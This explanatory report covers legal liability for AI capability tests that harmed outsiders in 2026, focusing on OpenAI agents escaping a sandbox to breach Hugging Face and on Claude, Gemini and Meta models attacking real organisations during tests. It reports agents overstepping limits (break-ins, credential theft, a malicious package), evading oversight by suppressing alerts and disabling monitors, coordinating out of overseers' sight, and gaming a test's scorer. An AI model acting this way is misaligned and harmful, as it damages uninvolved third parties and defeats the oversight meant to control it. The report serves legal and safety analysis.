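# Who is responsible when AI testing harms outsiders: incidents, lawsuits and policy options

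## How AI testing can harm outsiders, and the legal ideas involved

Companies that train AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. In 2026, some of these tests affected people who had no part in them. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) lists disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had hacked into other organisations. A model that is not yet on sale can now break into a stranger's computer and do damage there, and it is unclear who has to pay, who has to report the event, and whether anyone will be held responsible in court. Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

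### Why developers test for dangerous abilities

Developers run these tests to learn what a model could help someone do, so they can decide what protections it needs. The large developers have each published a framework that sets thresholds for certain abilities and commits the company to further checks or safeguards once a model reaches them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, describes two recurring thresholds for hacking. A model reaches one if it gives significant help to a person with little expertise who wants to mount a sophisticated attack, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

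A high score alone does not settle either point. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an ability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Evaluators therefore have to compare what the same attacker could do with and without the model.

Tests that only ask a model questions pose little risk to outsiders. Riskier tests have an agent work on real software. An agent is a model set up to take actions on computers over many steps with little human direction. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a larger version in which the agent has to move from machine to machine through a simulated network. Evaluators usually give the agent a command line and hacking tools because they want to find the upper limit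 of its ability.

For the same reason, they often remove the model's safeguards. A commercial model normally refuses many hacking requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing at three points: before they apply any safety measures, after they apply them, and close to release. The argument for the earliest test is that attackers can get around safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that testing the model without safeguards gives an estimate of the harm an adversary with unrestricted access could cause. The estimate is only approximate, because evaluators can never be sure they have found everything the model can do. In its first public notice about the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation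 for running its ExploitGym hacking test without the usual classifiers.

With those restraints gone, protecting outsiders depends mostly on the test environment, which engineers call a sandbox. OpenAI's later technical report describes how its sandbox was supposed to work. Each run took place in a separate container, a walled-off workspace with a command line and programming tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections from outside it. Agents sometimes need to install software, so an internal server held copies of common packages so that the containers did not have to contact public sites directly. The controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and connections to forbidden destinations, and to record what each model did on the network.

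The test environment was only partly isolated from the internet. Some workloads had no internet access and others had limited browsing. OpenAI writes that the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. The package server was a small gap left for convenience, and the agents got out through it in July.

Security firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malware they study cannot do damage elsewhere. Some now doubt that full isolation suits AI. Dan Lahav heads Irregular, a testing company whose misconfigurations gave models internet access during some evaluations. He argued in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and he and others have suggested controlled access to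 realistic online settings, including the internet. CSIS, by contrast, argues that after the recent containment failures, tests should not try to reproduce sensitive real systems perfectly. The developer gains most of the benefit of a realistic test, while an outsider bears much of the harm if containment fails.

### How a testing incident differs from harm by a product

An imaginary case illustrates the differences. A tile wholesaler with six employees keeps its orders in an online database. In another state, an AI developer is testing an agent by having it look for a hidden file on a simulated network. The agent finds a gap in the sandbox, reaches the internet, treats the wholesaler's server as part of the exercise and overwrites the orders. The wholesaler loses a week's business and pays a consultant to rebuild the records.

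The wholesaler has no contract with the developer. Software makers and their customers have divided much of their risk by contract, but the wholesaler has no warranty to rely on, and the developer has no clause capping what it owes the wholesaler. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an "implicit liability wall" around software makers. It says that most liability outside contract concerns harm in the physical world, and that lawyers have struggled to define proper care in writing code.

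Outsiders are left with tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation whether or not they had any dealings with the defendant. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

No user misused the agent, either. When a criminal uses a released model to write malware, the developer can blame the criminal, and American courts tend not to hold a defendant liable if it could not have foreseen what the third party would do. Here the developer has no one else to blame, except perhaps a contractor that helped run the test. The developer wrote the task, supplied the tools and switched off the filters, though it did not ask for the break-in. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, likewise observed that the models in the July attack had instructions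 to hack, but none to leave the test or enter another company's servers.

The wholesaler also has less evidence than the developer. It has a broken database and some server logs, while the developer has the instructions it gave the agent, the record of the agent's steps, the network settings, and any alerts its staff saw or ignored. A victim may not even learn that an AI model was involved. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, said in the Claims Journal article that there may be victims nobody knows about.

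Outside reviewers may see only what the developer lets them see. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July attack but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report traces related behaviour back to May. By contrast, someone hurt by a product on sale, or their lawyers, can usually buy another copy and examine it.

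Finally, many of the rules that protect people from dangerous goods apply only once the goods reach the market. A model under test has not reached the market and may never do so. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The main legal terms

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction, quoted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defines it as the "failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to oneself or to others". Jurors must ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's place. The wholesaler would therefore need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as closing the gap in the sandbox or watching the agent's outgoing traffic.

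It would also have to link that lapse to the damage. Suppose the developer's staff carelessly left an alert unread until morning, but the agent had wiped the database within two minutes of escaping. The carelessness made no difference to the damage, so a claim based only on the unread alert would ordinarily fail. However, courts often require less proof of this link when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

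Another limit in testing incidents is that the harm must be of a foreseeable kind. Two years before the Hugging Face attack, Van der Merwe and his co-authors published the example of a computer worm, written by a model during a capability test, that escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A developer would now have some trouble arguing that nobody had thought of the possibility. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly argued in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that foreseeability should be easier to prove now that such events have begun to happen.

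The general duty of care covers injury to people and damage to property but is narrower for other kinds of harm. The wholesaler's case could therefore depend on whether overwritten order records count as damaged property or as a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover economic injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

Under **strict liability**, a defendant must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. The wholesaler would have to show that the developer's agent did the damage, but not that the developer was careless. American law applies one form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Courts rarely add activities to this category. When deciding whether an activity belongs, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care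 can reduce it, how common the activity is, and how much value it has for society.

Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the analogy of a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked. Leaving it unlocked is negligence. Under strict liability for wild animals, the owner would have to pay for the harm even if the tiger had broken a good lock.

Another form of liability without personal fault makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing. If one of the developer's employees had broken into the wholesaler's server while doing their job, the developer would probably be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has noted that the law currently treats AI agents very differently.

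**Product liability** is the body of rules for defective products. Some of these rules impose strict liability, while others come close to negligence, and the mixture varies from state to state. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies product liability to a business that "sells or distributes a defective product". A claimant therefore needs a product, a defect, and a sale or distribution.

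The law is unsettled on whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida decided in 2025 that an AI chatbot was one. The wholesaler would have difficulty bringing a product claim because the developer had not supplied the agent in the test to anyone. If the developer had sold the agent to a delivery company, and a defect had then led it to wipe the wholesaler's records, such a claim would be possible. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability does not cover harm from models a company uses internally, but that negligence does.

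**Incident reporting** is a duty to tell a public authority about specified events within a set time. NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish it from information sharing and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments that does not require a particular event to trigger it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage.

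A reporting law has to specify which events qualify, who must report them, to whom, and by when. If the agent had reached the wholesaler's login page but failed to get in, that would have been a near miss, which the law might or might not cover. The company reports to the authority, so the wholesaler won't necessarily hear about the incident, and reporting it doesn't cover the consultant's fee.

**A safe harbour** reduces or removes liability for a party that meets stated conditions. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, describes a version that gives companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. If the developer had met such conditions, the wholesaler might recover nothing, even with good proof that the sandbox was badly built. A more modest safe harbour could cap damages instead. ARI also describes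 no-fault compensation, under which the wholesaler would receive payment without proving that anyone was at fault.

### Rules before harm, soon after it, and later

Standards, licences and audits apply before anything has gone wrong. A standard might forbid developers from running an agent without safeguards on any machine that can reach the internet, and an auditor might check the developer's sandbox against that standard before a test begins. A regulator can penalise a breach even if no outsider is harmed, whereas a claim for damages depends on harm.

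Reporting comes next, within a period set by law. Its main use is to let an authority know what is happening across the industry while there may still be time to warn others.

Damages, penalties and prosecution come last. Damages go to the injured party, so someone must have been injured, while penalties go to the state. Prosecution usually depends on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to apply when no employee meant the break-in to happen. Calo thinks a company would have to be at least reckless.

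Courts treat the breach of a safety statute or an accepted industry standard as strong evidence of negligence, so a rule written to prevent break-ins could later help the wholesaler win its case. But a developer that followed every regulation can still lose a negligence suit, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

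## OpenAI and Hugging Face: what happened and what the company knew

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends on what its staff knew and when. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful case because several parties have published accounts of it. Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the attack. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research released theirs. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this attack and others. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

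Records from both companies establish the order of events, and OpenAI has admitted several lapses. California has not yet proved its other allegations, which mostly concern how much OpenAI knew about the danger and why it continued.

### The attack day by day

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after repairing its package server. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI, and all times are in UTC.

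| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet just after midnight. Later that day they turn the package server into a message board. |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login. They use it as a base. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board. |
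| 11 July | At 04:38 a Hugging Face server returns confidential data to an agent. At 16:07 an agent runs its first command on one of the company's servers. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. The last action that Hugging Face recovered is from 14:14. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI system. |
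| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents and start shutting down the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

California puts the length of the attack at roughly two and a half days. That fits the period from the first leak of confidential data on 11 July to the last recovered action on 13 July, a little under 58 hours. Hugging Face later published a reconstruction that starts at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still working their way through other people's systems. Counted from then, the campaign lasted about four and a half days. Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

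Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in the week beginning 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the break-in. Staff reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. When they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. OpenAI had turned its filters off for the test, so the attacking agents did not face the same restrictions.

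Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first public notice, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. The technical report partly reconciles the two accounts. The alert on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI had therefore detected misbehaviour by its agents, but it did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening and needed Hugging Face's help to link the two.

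### How many agents took part, and what they took

Two figures attached to the attack are 1,200 agents and 17,000 attacks. OpenAI's technical report contains neither.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood study by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. California's "hundreds" is consistent with the 700 figure. These numbers are estimates because the investigators had far more material than three people could read and used AI tools, which they call often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

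The second figure comes from Hugging Face, which reported more than 17,000 recorded events in its first notice. Its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. An action can be as small as one typed command. This was one intrusion with thousands of steps, so it is wrong to describe it as 17,000 attacks.

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. They also changed a private code repository and proposed an edit to it that never reached the live service. The research prototype did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset.

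Customers seem to have lost little. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and had read some technical records of search queries. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the available logs does not prove that no data left the company's systems. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, which would have been necessary even if the agents had not touched customer data.

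The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the ExploitGym test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, though both companies at first thought they were trying to steal the answers. Many agents had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but considered going ahead anyway. Other agents refused to take part.

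### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's technical report, which dates the main signs.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to break through the package server and failed. Within days, agents were leaving one another notes on that server, and on 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. The same day, other agents with limited web access found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to create a repository and run a small program on the site.

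An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the agents' use of Hugging Face in May took place in unrelated research and has no known link to the July intrusion. The May activity may not have caused the July attack, but it was still a warning, because agents were already using strangers' credentials on the site they would attack six weeks later.

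On 27 June, a security tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for this advice. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June and kept using them until early July.

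**4 and 5 July.** The agents' traffic crashed the package server. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, added programs and other evidence that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI says it treated the matter as a security breach. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known weaknesses and reported one of them to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

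OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and that information had not reached the people who needed it when the tests restarted. The leaders seem to have missed the problem, though "ignored" better describes the decision to let the June test continue.

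Almost all of this evidence about staff comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigators did not examine how the company responded. OpenAI set their date range to begin on 26 June, slightly earlier than press coverage suggested, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The admissions that hurt OpenAI are probably reliable, because it had little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were other warnings.

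California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety, which goes beyond what the company has admitted. OpenAI has not publicly responded to these claims individually. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

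### Other incidents, and why the counts differ

A week after its first notice, OpenAI wrote that agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It said then that it had found nothing else of similar severity or scale.

The list has since grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, names several further cases from the complaint:

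- RubyGems, a public library of code that many applications depend on
- DseWiki, a German website
- the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia
- Australian government websites, from which agents took data

OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In some of them, according to California, the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

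California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By 16 October, the company had published only 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

These numbers count different things. The 80 are episodes during testing, and California's description doesn't limit them to episodes that reached an outsider. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, for example, was a loss of control even though it happened inside the company. The 19 are cases that OpenAI decided to write up. "Dozens" refers to organisations, and a single episode can involve several of them. The July attack alone involved Hugging Face, Modal's customer and accounts on other services. The counts also depend on when they were made, because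 OpenAI was still reviewing old records and finding more episodes in the autumn.

Some of the unpublished cases may have been harmful, but subtracting 19 from 80 does not show that OpenAI is hiding 61 attacks on outsiders. The attorney general's office says it cannot check, because OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about. The complaint alleges that the office's subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it says it has notified affected organisations and will keep working with the attorney general.

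### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had stopped work on the research prototype's family of models and cut off access to them, but on 29 July staff found one more little-used version and switched it off. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

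Among the longer-term changes, high-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another machine such as the package server. These tests now run behind two separate sets of network controls, so one flaw should not be enough to let an agent out.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses AI systems to read a model's written reasoning and check its actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. New rules set out who must respond, who can stop a test and who coordinates any notice to outsiders.

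Finally, OpenAI is training the models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

These measures address most of the failures that OpenAI has admitted, particularly the June decision to let a test continue. However, when the company described them in August, it was still building some of them, including tools to halt tests automatically. AI monitors also have weaknesses. METR has told Congress that many leading developers depend mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). METR's October study, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), found gaps in the system that OpenAI was using in July. Also in October, according to Boone, OpenAI disclosed that agents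 working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

### Foreseeability, control, detection and disclosure

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a reasonable defense for not finding those flaws, but a weaker one for not expecting an escape, because agents had already reached the internet through the same server in May and June.

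The test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have found the unsolved tasks in its own results and removed them, or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

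OpenAI also had most of the control over the test. It ran the test on its own machines, and Hugging Face says ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating it. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models normally have, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company calls some of these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that telling an agent to stay within bounds is an easy precaution. It need not make the agent any worse at hacking the intended target, so OpenAI might have kept that instruction and still measured what it wanted to.

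Other parties could have made the attack harder. JFrog's software and Hugging Face's servers had flaws, some users had left credentials public, and Modal's customer had left an application open. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since fixed its vulnerabilities and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A court could take these weaknesses into account, but only OpenAI knew that the test was running and could have stopped it.

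OpenAI's most damaging admission about detection is that it already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used lessons from this attack to improve its monitoring. But even a weaker monitor would have had several days of open discussion on the message board to check.

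OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it understood what had happened, and told the public a day later. But it did not disclose the May activity on Hugging Face until its August report, three months after the activity happened, and it did not say in that report when its staff first learned of it. A warning in May could have led Hugging Face to search its public datasets for other exposed credentials, including the 14 that the agents found in July.

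## Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK institute: responsibility shared with outside testers

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on its own machines, so responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face falls mostly on OpenAI. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer hands part of the testing to someone else. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations from test environments that the same contractor, Irregular, had built. In another case, a British government body ran the test and deliberately gave the models internet access.

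### Irregular's part

Irregular builds simulated networks and hacking tasks and tests developers' models on them before release. Its August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes batches of thousands of runs with a usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In one test, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach data in a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that nobody is using such a name, but this time they missed a little-known website that used it. The environment also had an internet connection it should not have had, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real website instead of the simulated one.

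Irregular attributes the choice of name to "human oversight" and admits it unintentionally left the connection open. Its customers Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave consistent accounts, all naming the firm and describing a misconfiguration. Google referred only to a testing partner, which The Wall Street Journal identified as Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

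Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular promises to agree each test's set-up more clearly with customers to prevent "future misunderstandings". Neither company has explained what Anthropic asked for or what Irregular thought it had agreed to provide. Anthropic is partly responsible for the configuration error if it never specified a sealed network or never checked for one.

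Irregular also says that its customers' later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" from the one Anthropic published first, and that the issue began with a single test scenario. That may be true of the test with the matching name, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its incidents, and the matching name explains only one of them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

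Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed, and published that case on 9 September with a much longer analysis of the first three.

The four tests had a similar design. Irregular built the environments. Anthropic prompted its model, Claude, to retrieve a hidden piece of data and told it that it had no internet access, which was false. The prompts did not limit where Claude could search. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its commercial products, and each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

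Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, Anthropic said in July. The model failed to find the data on its simulated target, searched for anything else with the company's name, and found the real business. It downloaded the email addresses of the site's users, read chat histories and deleted a user account. Four separate runs attacked the same business. In one, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. Irregular has confirmed that models from several customers targeted the site. The owner would therefore have trouble proving which developer's model did which damage, and the records that could prove it belong to the developers and Irregular.

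Anthropic is now more worried about Claude Mythos 5. That model read that employees of its fictional target would install a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their code, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could get one. It then found a disposable email service and published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the firm's live database.

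An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours, as configured. The model investigated its surroundings at length, concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into a neighbouring company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software, so the model kept working on a task it could not complete. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it went through Irregular's open connection to an outsider's machine, where it gained administrator access, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

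Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened. The earliest of the other three, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. On 27 July, Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations it knew about at the time. It had reached two of those organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed an intrusion. It has since notified everyone affected. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

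### Meta and Google

Meta has published far less. Its model, Muse Spark 1.1, was taking a capture-the-flag test when Irregular's misconfiguration gave it internet access. Meta said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a source who said the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta has not named the victim, released the model's instructions or dated the break-in. It would not disclose more about what the model did, according to a national radio report carried by WUWM (2026). Irregular says it made sure affected parties were notified.

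Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. In two runs it found login details in public code repositories, and in another it guessed passwords until one worked. Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. It also says that no damage resulted and that all three companies know about the incident. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had not announced the incident earlier because "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

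Gemini's stopping was better than carrying on, but it had already got past a stranger's password by guessing. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, though Anthropic still thought it had gone too far first. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within its next ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that a model is well behaved, and Google has not published a comparable experiment.

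OpenAI also had an incident with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited the real website with the matching name, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI, too, had told its models they had no internet access.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network from 25 to 28 July. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In its prompt, AISI listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute regards that omission as a possible contributing cause.

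UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the developer who maintained it. The developer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Agents also sent phishing emails to real developers, The Record reported. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

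GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller but shows how tests can interfere with one another. The other developer's agent had publicly exposed an access token for GitHub, the code-sharing site, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it.

The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and contained the activity within about an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days. The break-ins from Irregular's environments took much longer to catch. The institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding real-time monitoring to future tests.

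In August the institute could not say whether the agents had understood they were dealing with real people, and it called for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident, The Record reported. In some cases an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. The institute saw no clear indication that the same activity would occur outside tests.

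Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that reproduces behaviour from this incident and from its own. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

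The institute chose the conditions, and the model did things that the exercise did not require, so a connection left open by accident does not explain the incident.

### A faulty environment or a badly behaved model

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). The prompt had told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. On that account, whoever configured the network and whoever should have checked it are mainly at fault. If the model behaved badly even given what it had been told, the company that trained it is at fault, because a contractor has no control over training.

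By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that its models were misaligned as well, though it still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. It says that the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

Much of the evidence comes from replays in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original run and edited the text it saw. They restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it kept acting outside the test at about the same rate, roughly 45 per cent.

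An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model at once in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Both experiments replayed the same run, so they do not establish how the model would respond to warnings in general.

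Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, the model touched the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. This fell to about 23 per cent when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and in most of those cases the model only read pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target when it had a working way to end the task without penalty.

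These results weaken the case for blaming Irregular alone. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and it now thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had clearly stated what was in scope. The results also weaken the case for blaming training alone, since simple instructions made such a difference.

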